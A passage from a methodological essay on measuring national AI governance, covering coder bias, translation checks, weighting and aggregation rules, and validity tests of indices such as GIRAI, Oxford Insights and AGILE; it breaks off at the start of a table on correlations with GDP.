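Little and Meng (2023), in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*, note that most evidence of a global decline in democracy comes from expert ratings. They looked instead at indicators that require less judgment, such as election results, and found little sign of a decline over the past decade. They consider whether leaders may have learned to undermine democracy in subtle ways that these indicators don't capture, or whether experts may have become harsher, perhaps because they kept reading that democracy was in crisis. *Expert Bias and Democratic Erosion*, a study of how experts perceive American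 democracy, notes that Little and Meng lean toward the second explanation but remain open to both.

The V-Dem team replied in *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding* (Knutsen, Marquardt and colleagues, 2024), which discusses both Little and Meng's data and the wider question of how to measure democracy. The main difficulty with relying on observable facts is that they cover too little. A count of election results, for example, misses a government that leaves elections alone but intimidates judges and journalists. Critics of expert ratings can answer that wider coverage is of little use if nobody can tell a change in the country from a change in the experts.

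We can't settle the matter with V-Dem's own model, since Pemstein and colleagues say that it "largely assumes away" systematic biases other than differences in thresholds. Suppose *z* stays at 0.5 from 2014 to 2024, but alarming news makes five lenient experts perceive it as 0.6 lower. They would mostly have given a 3 in 2014 and would mostly give a 2 in 2024. Their agreement would make the decline look well established. An expert whose ratings didn't fall would look unreliable, and the model could give those ratings less weight. Vignettes might not reveal the bias either. If it comes from which events experts hear about, it won't affect how they rate a vignette, because the vignette supplies all the facts.

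*Measuring Backsliding with Observables*, co-written by Daniel Pemstein, the main developer of V-Dem's model, used observable indicators to check subjective scores. It found that average democracy levels had stayed the same or declined modestly at most, and that ratings by the think tank Freedom House in particular didn't follow the indicators. This supports Little and Meng's doubts about the size of the decline, but it doesn't prove that experts are biased, because subtle repression would also make ratings differ from the indicators. In *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding*, Little and Meng (2024) say everyone involved in the dispute accepts that democracy is declining in at least some countries.

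A bias that affects every country equally distorts trends but not the ranking for a single year. If experts become harsher mainly about countries that are often in the news, that bias distorts the ranking too.

Researchers who code AI policy could run a similar check. If coders report that countries are regulating AI more strictly each year, the number of laws that name a fine, a deadline or an enforcement body should also be rising. This count leaves out much of what makes a law strict, but if it stays flat while the coders' ratings rise, the researchers should have coders rate a mix of old and new documents with the dates removed.

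### Who codes which country in AI policy studies

AI policy researchers often compare countries but rarely test whether their coding is comparable across them. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* records what 19 countries and the EU require of AI models that can perform many kinds of task. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) applies an adapted version of AGORA's codes to 44 government and company documents. Two other studies examine national AI strategies: *Strategic Alignment Patterns in National AI Policies* (Azin and Zandhessami, 2025) and *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies* (Faveri and Bhasin, 2026).

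| Study | Who coded each country | Agreement reported | What the checks test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twenty jurisdictions | One of five researchers | None | Accuracy, one country at a time |
| Siddiqui and colleagues | Researchers fluent in Chinese and English | None | Consistency within the team |
| Azin and Zandhessami | Two researchers, independently | Kappa of 0.78 and 0.72 | Consistency within the team |
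| Faveri and Bhasin | Not specified | None | Each code has a supporting quote |

The twenty-jurisdiction study has the most elaborate checks. Its researchers used the same search terms everywhere and a shared flow chart to decide which documents to include. They extracted most provisions with the help of Anthropic's Claude Opus, checked every field against the original text, and marked each of these records as high or low confidence. A second researcher had to approve each low-confidence record. Local experts then checked the findings for each jurisdiction, in interviews for Canada, Chile and Japan and in writing for the rest.

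These are sensible ways to catch mistakes, but none of them shows whether the five researchers applied the same standard. The second researcher reads only records that someone has marked as doubtful, so a misreading that nobody doubted isn't checked. No record was marked low at publication, so the final flags don't show how many had needed a second reader. Local experts can check the report on their own country and may notice a missing law, but an expert on Kenya who never sees the coding for Singapore can't say whether the two are comparable.

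The study finds about 30 provisions that require a public authority to assess large-scale risks from AI, and 10 of them are British. Britain may well be unusual, because it has built up a lot of government capacity to study AI. But a different researcher might have found 7 or 13 British provisions in the same documents, and the study doesn't measure how much counts usually vary between researchers.

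The codebook also favors the EU. The study checks legal definitions of general-purpose AI for six features, such as large scale and the ability to perform many tasks, and only the EU's definitions cover all six. The study acknowledges that this result is partly built in, because the framework draws heavily on the EU's AI Act. The EU would keep this advantage even if coders agreed perfectly.

Siddiqui and colleagues looked for subjects on which the United States and China might cooperate. They coded passages in the original languages, flagged uncertain cases for discussion, and had an editor check samples from the whole collection. They chose not to calculate a formal measure of agreement between coders because they considered this kind of coding a matter of interpretation. Two of them then independently rated how far the countries' positions overlapped on each subject, and discussed any ratings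 that differed until they agreed. They found at least moderate overlap on every major type of risk except privacy.

Bilingual coders help because they can notice when a Chinese term and its usual English translation mean different things. But people looking for common ground may be generous about what counts as overlap. Publishing the two original sets of ratings would have given readers some idea of how much judgment the coding involved.

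The collection also has about twice as many Chinese documents as American ones, and the kinds of documents differ. The American company documents are mostly papers that accompany model releases, whereas the Chinese ones include long policy papers, which have more room for any given topic.

### What a single agreement score can hide

Of the four, only Azin and Zandhessami report agreement between coders. Two researchers independently coded every strategy. Their kappa was 0.78 for which goals and policy tools a strategy contains, and their weighted kappa was 0.72 for how closely those goals and tools are connected. Because the same two people read every country's strategy, the results are more comparable than if a different person had read each one.

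However, both figures pool all countries. Suppose the strategies are equally long and each code applies to half of the cases. If the two researchers had a kappa of 0.90 on 14 strategies written in English and 0.50 on six translated ones, the overall kappa would still be 0.78. It's also unclear how many strategies the figures cover, because the text gives the number as "15-20" while a table lists 20.

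After measuring agreement, the researchers resolved disagreements by discussion and sent hard cases to a third person. Grimmer, King and Superti (2015), in *The Unreliability of Measures of Intercoder Reliability*, warn that researchers can get severely biased results if they reach an agreement threshold, resolve the remaining cases arbitrarily and then ignore them. Discussion is better than an arbitrary choice, but comparisons could still be biased if most of the disputed cases come from a few countries. Reporting kappa separately for each language would show whether they do.

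Both researchers also relied on English translations where they needed them. They preferred official translations, then professional ones from the OECD's collection, and otherwise commissioned certified translators. If a translator turned a vague intention into a firm commitment, both researchers would read the same firm commitment and agree about it, so their agreement would not reveal the error.

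Faveri and Bhasin avoided translation by leaving out 11 strategies that weren't in English, which they list as a limitation. Of the 74 national strategies they coded, 23 (31 percent) have goals related to human rights. If none of the missing 11 had such goals, the share would be 27 percent, and if all of them did, it would be 40 percent. Their finding that most strategies lack human rights goals therefore holds in either case. Leaving out strategies that aren't in English might still change a finding about a region where few governments publish in English.

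### Checking translations

The twenty-jurisdiction team couldn't read Arabic, German, Hebrew or Korean documents well enough to work from the originals alone. It used *round-trip translation*, in which one language model translates a text into English, another translates the English back, and someone compares the result with the original. The models were Claude Opus and a Mistral model. People reviewed important differences and consulted experts where necessary. Of the study's 587 records, 98 come from translated text.

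Translating a text into English and back is good at catching omissions and gross errors, such as a lost "not", but weaker at catching changes in legal meaning. German statutes often say that an authority *soll* do something, which translators usually render as "should". In German administrative law, however, *soll* generally binds the authority except in unusual cases. If the second model turns "should" back into *soll*, the text passes the check, but an English-speaking coder may still record a recommendation. The study's codebook distinguishes "must" from "should", so such errors could affect its findings about how much AI governance is binding.

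A bilingual lawyer could code some of the originals without seeing the English, while the usual team codes the translations. Comparing the two sets of codes tests whether translation changes the code. Researchers care about this rather than how well the translation reads, because a clumsy translation does no harm if it leads to the right code.

Official multilingual texts offer an even better test. The EU's AI Act has 24 language versions with equal legal force. If a coder who reads the German version finds more binding duties than a coder who reads the English one, the difference can't come from the law itself. For Chinese and English, researchers could use the 2024 United Nations resolution on AI that the United States led and China co-sponsored, since the UN publishes its resolutions in both languages.

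The same texts would be useful for testing language models. A team that uses one model for every country avoids differences between strict and lenient coders, but the model may be stricter in some languages than in others. Running it on the English, German and Greek versions of the same articles would show whether it is. Pemstein and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap in their own method, which doesn't allow for an expert who applies different thresholds to different countries.

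### A shared test for a small team

Most AI governance projects have too few coders to estimate thresholds as V-Dem does, but they can have everyone code some of the same material. Suppose all five researchers in a project code the same 60 provisions, drawn from every country and translated where necessary. One marks 36 of them as binding and another marks 24. They agree on 44, the first alone marks 14 as binding, and the second alone marks two. The first researcher's rate is 20 percentage points higher, with a 95 percent interval of about 8 to 32 points. If the first researcher then codes 45 percent of one country's provisions as binding and the second codes 30 percent of another's, the team shouldn't report that the first country is stricter, because the difference between the researchers could account for the whole gap. An overall agreement score wouldn't reveal this problem, because it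 doesn't show which researcher marks more provisions as binding.

The team could also add a few vignettes, such as an invented provision in which a ministry "requests" that companies test their models and the text mentions no penalty. Coders may disagree about whether this is binding, and they could have good reasons. A Japanese expert told the twenty-jurisdiction team that companies in Japan understand ministry guidance to mean "obey", and that the pressure to comply comes through government purchasing instead of the courts. A coder who knows this might correctly mark the request as binding in Japan but not in Canada. The vignette therefore has to state whether companies depend on the ministry for contracts and usually comply. If coders still disagree once they have the same facts, they are using different standards.

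## Combining codes into country scores

Even if coders apply the same standard in every country, researchers who want one score per country must decide how to combine the codes. Munck and Verkuilen (2002), in *Conceptualizing and Measuring Democracy*, call this step aggregation. They argue that the rule for combining indicators is a claim about the concept, so researchers need a theory of how the parts fit together before they choose a rule. They reviewed the most widely used democracy datasets and concluded that even the best had important weaknesses.

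Suppose an index of AI regulation scores countries from 0 to 1 on their laws and on enforcement:

| | Law | Enforcement | Mean | Geometric mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 0.9 | 0.2 | **0.55** | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| Country B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | **0.50** | **0.50** |

A leads on the mean, and would also lead if the researchers simply added the two scores. B leads on the other two rules.

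Using the mean implies that good laws make up for poor enforcement, point for point. Using the minimum implies that a country regulates only as well as its weaker part, which fits a concept whose conditions are all necessary. The geometric mean, the square root of the two scores' product, is in between. If A's enforcement score fell to 0.1, a perfect law score would restore its mean but not its geometric mean.

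The mean is hard to defend in a study of how well regulation protects people, because a law that nobody enforces protects few of them. It makes more sense as a measure of how active a government is. The minimum also has a drawback, because a single coding error can determine a country's whole score.

### How developers build AI indices

The Global Index on Responsible AI (GIRAI) has 38 indicators. Adeleke, Adams and colleagues (2026), in *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026*, explain how they calculate it. Researchers who know each country collect evidence for 23 of the indicators, such as laws, government programs and the work of civil society organizations. The other 15 come from existing datasets, including V-Dem's. The index has five equally weighted dimensions, such as "Labour and Skills" and "Trust and Safety". In each dimension, AI policy counts for 60 percent, civil society engagement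 for 10 percent and enabling conditions, such as the rule of law, for 30 percent:

score = penalty × average of the five dimensions (0.6 × policy + 0.1 × civil society + 0.3 × conditions)

The penalty applies to governments that have used AI in ways the index considers unacceptable, such as social scoring. It takes 4 percent off the score for one documented case and 10 percent for four or more. Adeleke and colleagues want to prevent strong results elsewhere from fully offsetting such abuses, but the penalty is small. A country with a score of 70 and four cases would drop to 63, still ahead of a country with 62 and no cases.

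In late October 2026, the 2025 edition of the Government AI Readiness Index was the latest listed on Oxford Insights' website. According to *Data Critique*, the company used arithmetic means at every level of the 2024 edition, weighting all indicators, dimensions and pillars equally.

*An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) describes a third index, AGILE, by Zeng and colleagues, which reports the constraints countries face as well as their scores. Prabhakar and colleagues also propose their own scoring system, which they have not yet applied to any country's full set of policies. Evaluators would score what a country's official documents provide, from 1 (absent) to 5 (comprehensive), and cite a provision for each score. A country would get no credit for its wealth or computing power, which separates regulation from capability better than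 a readiness index does.

| | Countries | Indicators | Grouping |
|---|---|---|---|
| GIRAI 2026 | 135 | 38 | Five dimensions, each with three pillars |
| Oxford Insights 2025 | 195 | 69 | 14 dimensions in six pillars |
| AGILE 2025 | 40 | 43 | 17 dimensions in four pillars |
| Proposal by Prabhakar and colleagues | Seven and the EU | 25 criteria | Five categories |

### What a weight means

The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), written with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, explains that the weights in a mean are trade-offs. They determine how much of one indicator a country needs to make up for a lack of another, although people usually think of a weight as the importance of an indicator.

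On each of GIRAI's AI policy indicators, a country can get up to 16 points for its laws and strategies and up to six for government programs, at two points per program. For some types of document, being binding adds one point, so starting another program can be worth twice as much as making a policy binding. The developers may not have intended this weighting, but it affects every country's score.

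Another of GIRAI's rules can penalize a government for doing more. If researchers record two documents for an indicator, the country gets the average of the two scores. Suppose a country has a law worth 15 points that applies to both government and business, and then publishes a draft of a second law. A draft can get at most 3 points, so the country's score for documents would fall from 15 to 9 or lower. Using the higher of the two scores would avoid this.

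Weights also depend on how developers group the indicators. The OECD handbook warns that equal weights at one level can produce unequal weights at another. In GIRAI, "Data Protection and Privacy" is one of five indicators in its group, so it counts for 1.2 percent of the total. "Low-Carbon Energy Share" is one of two enabling conditions in its dimension, so it counts for 0.2 × 0.3 ÷ 2, or 3 percent. That is the same weight as AI safety policy, and few people would choose these weights if they assigned them directly.

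Prabhakar and colleagues propose giving equal weight to five categories, to the criteria within each category, and to the sub-criteria within each criterion. They say the EU's AI Act would get a 5 for legal force and Singapore's voluntary framework a 2. But legal force is one of at least four sub-criteria of enforceability, which is one of six criteria in its category, so its weight is at most 1/5 × 1/6 × 1/4, or 1/120. The three-point difference between binding law and voluntary guidance would therefore change the total by at most 0.025 on a five-point scale. Binding law would probably also raise the EU's scores on other sub-criteria, such as sanctions, but the total is still a poor indicator of whether a country's rules are binding.

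These are all *nominal* weights, the ones in the formula. An indicator's *effective* weight is its influence on the ranking, which also depends on how much countries differ on it. Suppose policy has a weight of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 10 points, while enabling conditions have a weight of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 25. A typical difference in policy moves the total by 6 points, and a typical difference in conditions moves it by 7.5. The ranking would then depend more on conditions, although policy has twice the nominal weight.

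An indicator with the same value for every country has no influence on how countries rank. GIRAI's researchers can count the EU's AI Act as a national framework for member states. This raises all of their scores but does little to separate them, so the gap between Italy (2nd) and Croatia (35th) must come mostly from other factors.

### Putting indicators on the same scale

Before averaging indicators with different units, researchers have to *normalize* them, or convert them to a common scale. A widely used method is min–max:

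normalized value = (value − minimum) ÷ (maximum − minimum) × 100

If three countries spend $10 million, $20 million and $30 million on AI oversight, min-max scaling from 0 to 100 gives them scores of 0, 50 and 100. Adding a fourth country that spends $210 million changes the first three scores to 0, 5 and 10. The gap between the first and third shrinks by 90 percent, although neither changed its spending. Extreme values can thus reduce an indicator's effective weight in comparisons among most countries.

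Researchers can avoid this by using the lowest and highest possible values instead of the observed ones. GIRAI does so for AI policy, where scores can range from 0 to 22. For enabling conditions it uses the observed values, so a country's score can fall between editions just because the highest-scoring country has improved.

### Missing data and double counting

Every index has gaps in its data, and each way of handling them favors some countries.

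If GIRAI's researchers record no documents for a country, it gets no points for documents. *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026), the report on the results, does not claim to cover undocumented initiatives. A government that acts but publishes little therefore scores lower than it should.

**Borrowing from similar countries.** Adeleke and colleagues usually fill gaps in the data on enabling conditions with the average of countries in the same region and income group. This is reasonable when few values are missing, and the data cover 96 percent of cases on average. But Palestine has no data for eight of the 15 conditions, and its rank moved by ten or more places when the gaps were left unfilled. Its rank may therefore reflect the method more than its policies.

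**Leaving the indicator out** is equivalent to giving the country its own average on the related indicators. Prabhakar and colleagues do this when evaluators can't determine whether a provision exists. If a country scores 4 on two sub-criteria and the third is unknown, its average is 4, but if the third score should have been 1, the correct average is 3. A government could therefore raise its score by keeping its weak areas out of public view. Prabhakar and colleagues' proposal partly addresses this by reporting how many sub-criteria evaluators could score.

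*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* calculates one component of its country scores as the mean of up to five sub-scores, "counting only non-zero fields". This is risky because it treats a true zero as missing. A country with sub-scores of 8, 6 and 0 would average 7, higher than the average of 5 for a country with 8, 6 and 1. The study avoids the problem for AI investment by setting a minimum of 0.5, but it rescales AI use by min–max within its sample. If that scale starts at zero, the country with the lowest use has that score left out of its average. A separate code for missing data would allow true zeros to be counted.

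*Double counting* gives one underlying fact more weight than the developers intended. The same study avoids an obvious case of this by using the higher of a country's domestic and EU scores for AI legislation, so member states don't get credit for both. But the component that includes this score also includes Oxford Insights' readiness ranking and the International Monetary Fund's AI Preparedness Index. Both measure digital infrastructure, so a country with good infrastructure can benefit twice in a component about democracy and governance.

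GIRAI's developers assessed 376 policy documents, an average of fewer than three per country, for 17 policy indicators. One broad strategy can probably earn points under many of these indicators. That is appropriate if the strategy covers each subject in substance, but most of the points depend on the document's type, and the strategy earns those again under every indicator it is counted for.

Correlated indicators can measure different things. The OECD handbook gives the example of the share of firms that use the internet and the share that have a website, which may capture different things despite a correlation of 0.88. Researchers therefore need to consider what the indicators mean before dropping one or reducing its weight.

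### Testing how much a ranking depends on these choices

In a *sensitivity analysis*, researchers recalculate the ranking with other defensible weights and rules, then report how far each country moves. The next table adds two countries to the earlier example. Country C scores 0.8 for law and 0.7 for enforcement, and country D scores 0.3 for law and 0.65 for enforcement.

| Weight on law | Rule | A | B | C | D |
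|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Mean | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| 70% | Mean | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| 30% | Mean | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 50% | Geometric mean | 4 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 70% | Geometric mean | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| 30% | Geometric mean | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| – | Minimum | 4 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| **Range of ranks** | | **2–4** | **2–3** | **1** | **2–4** |

C ranks first under every method. It beats B and D on both indicators, so no sensible method could rank either above it. The order of the other three countries depends on the method, which readers couldn't tell from a paper that published only the first row.

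It also helps to calculate the weight at which two countries swap ranks. When scores are combined using the mean, A ranks above B only if law has a weight above 43 percent, so a small shift from equal weights can reverse their order. A ranks above C only if law has a weight above 83 percent.

The OECD handbook noted in 2008 that very few developers considered uncertainty of this kind, but GIRAI's developers publish a range of ranks for every country. They had the index audited with an adapted version of a Joint Research Centre tool that implements many of the handbook's recommendations. The audit compared 47 ways of calculating the ranking. Of these, 42 were combinations of seven normalization methods, three sets of weights and two types of mean. The other five used ranks or compared countries in pairs.

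| | Published rank | Range of ranks |
|---|---|---|
| Norway | 1 | 1 |
| United States | 27 | 21–33 |
| Nigeria | 38 | 36–46 |
| China | 42 | 40–72 |
| Egypt | 48 | 39–48 |
| South Africa | 77 | 48–79 |

China's published rank is near the top of its range and South Africa's is near the bottom, probably because the weight on civil society rises from 10 to 33 percent when all three pillars count equally. If so, the 35-place gap between them depends heavily on how much civil society should count. Adeleke and colleagues say they keep its weight low partly because the data are less comparable. That is sensible, but it also favors countries where the government acts and civil society doesn't.

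Media Rights Agenda's *Global AI Governance Report Highlights Nigeria’s Progress* reports that Nigeria came 38th and was the best-performing country in Africa. Nigeria's range overlaps with Egypt's, so its lead may depend on the method. The ranges alone don't show whether it does, because both countries may move up or down together. The developers could publish the share of calculations in which Nigeria ranks above Egypt.

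The published ranges are also too narrow. They come from only 15 of the 47 calculations, all of which use ordinary means, and they leave out each country's highest and lowest rank. The audit found that geometric means changed the ranking most, but Adeleke and colleagues exclude them to stay consistent with their own method. They have a reasonable argument for ordinary means, since many countries still have zeros on AI policy and a single zero would make a country's plain geometric mean zero. But ordinary means assume that strength in one area can make up for weakness in another. This is among the most doubtful assumptions in the index, and the published ranges don't include the uncertainty it creates.

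Even the geometric means in the audit penalised uneven scores only mildly. To handle zeros, the auditors added 50 to each pillar score before taking the mean and subtracted 50 afterwards. Country A, with scores of 90 and 20, would get √(140 × 70) − 50 = 49 instead of the usual geometric mean of 42, which brings it closer to its ordinary mean of 55.

None of the 47 calculations allows for coding errors. The audit concludes that the index is "reliable", but this describes how stable the ranks are when the calculation changes, not whether other coders would have produced the same codes. Researchers could account for coding errors by repeatedly changing codes at random, at the rates found in a reliability study, and recalculating the ranking each time.

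Small differences in score deserve particular caution. Cruz (2025) reports in *Philippines improves seven spots in government AI readiness index* that the Philippines ranked 49th in the Oxford Insights index with 57.76 points. Egypt ranked 51st with 57.5. If all 69 indicators had equal weight, an 18-point change on one indicator would close the gap.

### A single score or a profile

According to the OECD handbook, a single score has several advantages. It summarizes a complex subject, is easier to interpret than dozens of indicators, and attracts public attention that can pressure governments. The OECD (2026) has since published its own composite, *The OECD.AI Index*, partly to track how governments carry out its recommendation on AI.

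Averaging many indicators also reduces random error. If each of 38 equally weighted indicators has an independent random error of about ten points, their average has an error of about 1.6 points. However, averaging doesn't remove errors that affect many indicators in the same direction, such as those made by a lenient coder.

The main objection to a single country score is that its weights are arbitrary. Defenders can answer that readers given a profile of separate scores will weigh them anyway, probably less consistently and without saying how. Some uses, such as a regression with AI regulation as its outcome, also require one number.

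A single score can hide what a reader needs to know. According to Middle East AI News, Egypt scored 100 for policy capacity in the 2025 Oxford Insights index, the same as Britain and Australia, but only 57.5 overall. If the index's six pillars have equal weight, Egypt's scores on the other five average 49. An Egyptian minister who saw only the total might commission another strategy, even though the country's weaknesses are in other areas.

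A US National Academies committee that examined measures of democracy recommended measuring different parts of the concept separately. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) takes a similar approach to AI. It assesses 24 countries on 22 indicators in six dimensions and warns readers not to treat the results as a ranking.

Profiles have drawbacks too. GIRAI's five dimensions and three pillars would give readers 15 numbers per country, or 2,025 in all, each less precise than the country's total score. Journalists may also add up the numbers themselves.

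Most AI governance research should present the profile of separate scores first, because the parts differ so much and there is little agreement on how to weigh them. Researchers who also need a total should choose the rule for combining scores before they see the ranking, explain why that rule fits the concept, and publish the range of ranks beside the total. They could also let readers set their own weights. A foundation looking for countries where it could support enforcement would do better to select those with strong laws and weak enforcement than those with a low total. It needs the separate scores to find them.

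## Testing whether the scores measure what they claim

A country ranking can stay the same under every reasonable set of weights and still measure something other than AI governance, such as national wealth. The scores can't be checked against a measure that everyone accepts as correct, because none exists for AI governance.

Psychologists had the same problem with traits such as anxiety. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) call such a trait a construct, and *construct validity* concerns whether test scores reflect it. To check this, researchers work out what else should be true if the scores do reflect the construct, then see whether it is. In one of their examples, a test has a correlation of 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear they have failed an exam. (A correlation of 1 means that two measures rise and fall together perfectly,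 and 0 means that they have no linear relationship.) The test might measure proneness to anxiety, but it might also measure academic ambition. If its scores also correlate with other people's ratings of how tense the students are, and are almost unrelated to the students' career aims, ambition becomes a poor explanation.

Cronbach and Meehl use the term *nomological network* for the theory that connects a construct to other constructs and to things people can observe. When a prediction from this theory fails, the test may not measure the construct, the theory may be wrong, or the study may have checked the prediction poorly. Suppose countries with high AI governance scores report as many AI incidents as other countries. The scores could be poor measures of governance, good governance might not prevent incidents, or well-governed countries might record a larger share of the incidents that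 occur.

Validity therefore depends on how a score is interpreted. An index could be a valid guide to which governments have published AI strategies but a poor guide to which citizens are best protected.

Adcock and Collier sort the evidence for validity into three types:

| Evidence | What researchers compare | What counts against the measure | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | The indicators and the definition | An element is missing, or belongs to another concept | Coders can misapply good indicators |
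| Convergent and discriminant | The scores and other measures, of the same concept and of different ones | Low correlation with the same concept, or high correlation with a different one | Measures can agree because they share data or errors |
| Nomological | The scores and a known cause or effect of the concept | A well-established relationship doesn't appear | The theory or the other measure may be wrong |

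### Comparing the indicators with the definition

Adcock and Collier take their example of a missing element from the sociologist Pamela Paxton. Several prominent scholars had defined democracy to include universal suffrage, but their indicators counted only whether men could vote. Paxton built an indicator that included women and got substantially different results. The opposite fault is an indicator that also measures another concept. Tatu Vanhanen's index of democracy used the share of votes that went to parties other than the largest, and critics objected that this partly measures a country's type of party system.

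The Global Index on Responsible AI may have a fault of the second type. It includes low-carbon energy, so a country with plenty of hydroelectric dams could gain up to three points without doing anything about AI. Responsible AI arguably includes the climate effects of data centers, which is a fair reason to include energy, but a country's dams may be much older than its AI policy. Recalculating the ranking without the indicator would show whether it changes the order of more than a few pairs of countries with close scores.

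This kind of check needs no statistics, and it is the only one of the three that researchers can finish before coding anything. But it can't detect coding errors. For example, governance failure belongs in a list of AI risks, but a language model still applied that code to too many documents.

### Separating the concept from the method

Two measures can agree because they use the same method, even if they are supposed to measure different things. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, give the example of a test of social intelligence that R. L. Thorndike examined in 1936. Three of its parts tested memory for names and faces, sense of humor, and the ability to recognize mental states. These parts correlated with one another at only 0.23 to 0.31, but each correlated more strongly, at 0.31 to 0.48, with the part of an ordinary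 mental ability test that used a similar task. The results gave no reason to think social intelligence was a separate ability.

Campbell and Fiske recommend measuring at least two concepts by at least two methods. For AI governance, the concepts could be how strict a country's rules are and how much capacity its government has to enforce them. One team could score both from documents while a panel of experts rated both. The correlations might look like this:

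| | Rules (documents) | Capacity (documents) | Rules (experts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Capacity (documents)** | 0.60 | | |
| **Rules (experts)** | 0.55 | 0.30 | |
| **Capacity (experts)** | 0.28 | 0.50 | 0.70 |

Campbell and Fiske look for four things in such a table:

- Measures of the same concept should have a substantial correlation. Here they do (0.55 for rules and 0.50 for capacity).
- These correlations should be higher than those between different concepts measured by different methods. They are, since the latter are 0.30 and 0.28.
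- They should also be higher than those between different concepts measured by the *same* method. They aren't, because those are 0.60 and 0.70.
- The concepts should be related in the same pattern whichever method researchers use. Checking this takes at least three concepts.

The third result is a warning that the experts may be giving countries they admire high ratings for everything, and that the document team may be giving more credit to governments that publish a lot. Reporting only the 0.55 would have made the measure of rules look better than it is.

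Campbell and Fiske found that most of the psychological tests they examined did badly by these standards. Researchers later developed statistical models to separate the effects of concepts and methods. According to *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, these models often fail to reach a solution, and experts don't agree on how to set them up. The paper recommends going back to Campbell and Fiske's comparisons, using correlations from a measurement model that researchers have already tested. For an AI governance team studying a few dozen countries, the plain table is probably the best place to start.

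### How closely AI indices agree

In *Are we ready for AI?*, Levy Yeyati (2025) calculated correlations among seven indices. Besides those already described, the seven include Stanford's Global AI Vibrancy Tool, a ranking by the British news company Tortoise Media, and the OECD's Going Digital index, which isn't specifically about AI.

| Indices | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Oxford Insights readiness and IMF preparedness | 0.93 |
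| Tortoise and Stanford vibrancy | 0.88 |
| AGILE and IMF preparedness | 0.72 |
| AGILE and Oxford Insights readiness | 0.50 |
| IMF preparedness and Stanford vibrancy | 0.32 |
| Tortoise and OECD Going Digital | 0.05 |
| Global Index on Responsible AI and Stanford vibrancy | −0.44 |

The average correlation between indices was 0.47 for the first five that Levy Yeyati compared, and 0.33 once AGILE and the Global Index on Responsible AI were added. Levy Yeyati concludes that the rankings "often disagree as much as they agree". This slightly overstates the disagreement, because a correlation isn't a percentage of agreement. If scores follow a bell curve, two indices with a correlation of 0.47 will put a random pair of countries in the same order about 66 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for unrelated indices.

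Low correlations count against an index only if the other index is supposed to measure the same thing. According to Portulans Institute's *The state of the art of existing AI indexes* (2025), Tortoise ranks countries by investment, innovation and implementation, whereas the Global Index on Responsible AI covers responsible implementation. A country could easily have a thriving AI industry and few safeguards. The responsible AI index's negative correlation with Stanford's tool is therefore mild evidence in its favor, since a high positive correlation would have suggested that it was just another measure of the AI industry.

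The 0.93 correlation between the Oxford Insights and IMF indices is more troubling. Levy Yeyati distinguishes *readiness*, the capacity to adopt AI, from *preparedness*, the capacity to adapt to the disruption it causes. A country with skilled officials and a weak welfare state should do well on the first and badly on the second, but with a correlation this high, few countries can have very different positions on the two indices. The two capacities may nearly always occur together, but the correlation could also arise because both indices measure digital infrastructure, or because general state capacity or wealth raises both scores. The agreement is therefore weak evidence that either index measures what its name suggests.

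Levy Yeyati also compared the innovation and research parts of six indices. Their average correlation was 0.58, which Levy Yeyati takes as a sign that indices give different results even when they measure similar things. Some of the difference may arise because these parts measure different concepts, as their labels range from "R&D" to "AI Development Level".

These comparisons also depend on which countries each index covers. Estonia ranks 5th on the IMF's index and 32nd on Tortoise's, and India's best and worst ranks across the indices are 61 places apart. But the IMF covers 174 countries and Stanford only 36. A country ranked 30th on both would show no gap, although it would be in the top fifth of the IMF's index and near the bottom of Stanford's. Levy Yeyati also plots each country's relative position, which avoids this problem.

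Correlations also usually shrink when an index covers only similar countries. Suppose two indices have a correlation of 0.80 worldwide. In a group of countries whose scores on one index vary half as much as they do worldwide, the correlation would fall to about 0.55, even if both indices were as accurate there as elsewhere. Researchers should therefore compare all indices on the same set of countries and report how many countries it contains.

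### How random error weakens a correlation

Random error also makes two indices look less alike than they are. Its effect on a correlation is

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability₁ × reliability₂)

Here reliability is the share of the variation in scores that doesn't come from random error. If two indices have reliabilities of 0.70 and 0.80 and their true correlation is 0.90, the observed correlation is 0.90 × √(0.70 × 0.80), or about 0.67. A researcher who saw the 0.67 might wrongly decide that the indices measured rather different concepts.

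The formula can also show when random error is a poor explanation for a low correlation. For a true correlation of 0.90 to appear as 0.47, two equally reliable indices would need reliabilities of about 0.52, meaning that nearly half of the variation in their scores would be noise. The Oxford Insights and IMF indices can't be that noisy if their errors are independent. Even if they measured exactly the same thing, their correlation of 0.93 would require the product of their reliabilities to be at least 0.86. The modest correlation of 0.50 between Oxford Insights and AGILE must therefore come mainly from something other than noise in the Oxford Insights scores, such as errors in AGILE, a difference in concepts, or AGILE's smaller set of 40 countries.

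Researchers can estimate the true correlation between two indices by dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the product of their reliabilities, but they need good estimates of reliability. An observed correlation of 0.80 with reliabilities of 0.70 and 0.80 would give a "true" correlation of 1.07, but a correlation can't exceed 1. Either the reliability estimates are too low or the two indices share some errors, which the formula doesn't allow for. Shared errors are likely when both indices take data from the same source.

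This calculation requires the reliability of the country scores, not just agreement between coders on single codes. Researchers could estimate that reliability by having two teams independently score the same 30 or so countries.

### When a score follows national income

Levy Yeyati describes the correlation between individual indices and GDP per capita as "mostly rather weak" and concludes that a country doesn't necessarily need a high income to be ready for AI. The supporting table is narrower than this claim. It covers only the parts of the indices that deal with innovation and research, and its label is simply "GDP":

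| Part of the index | Correlation with GDP |
|---|---|
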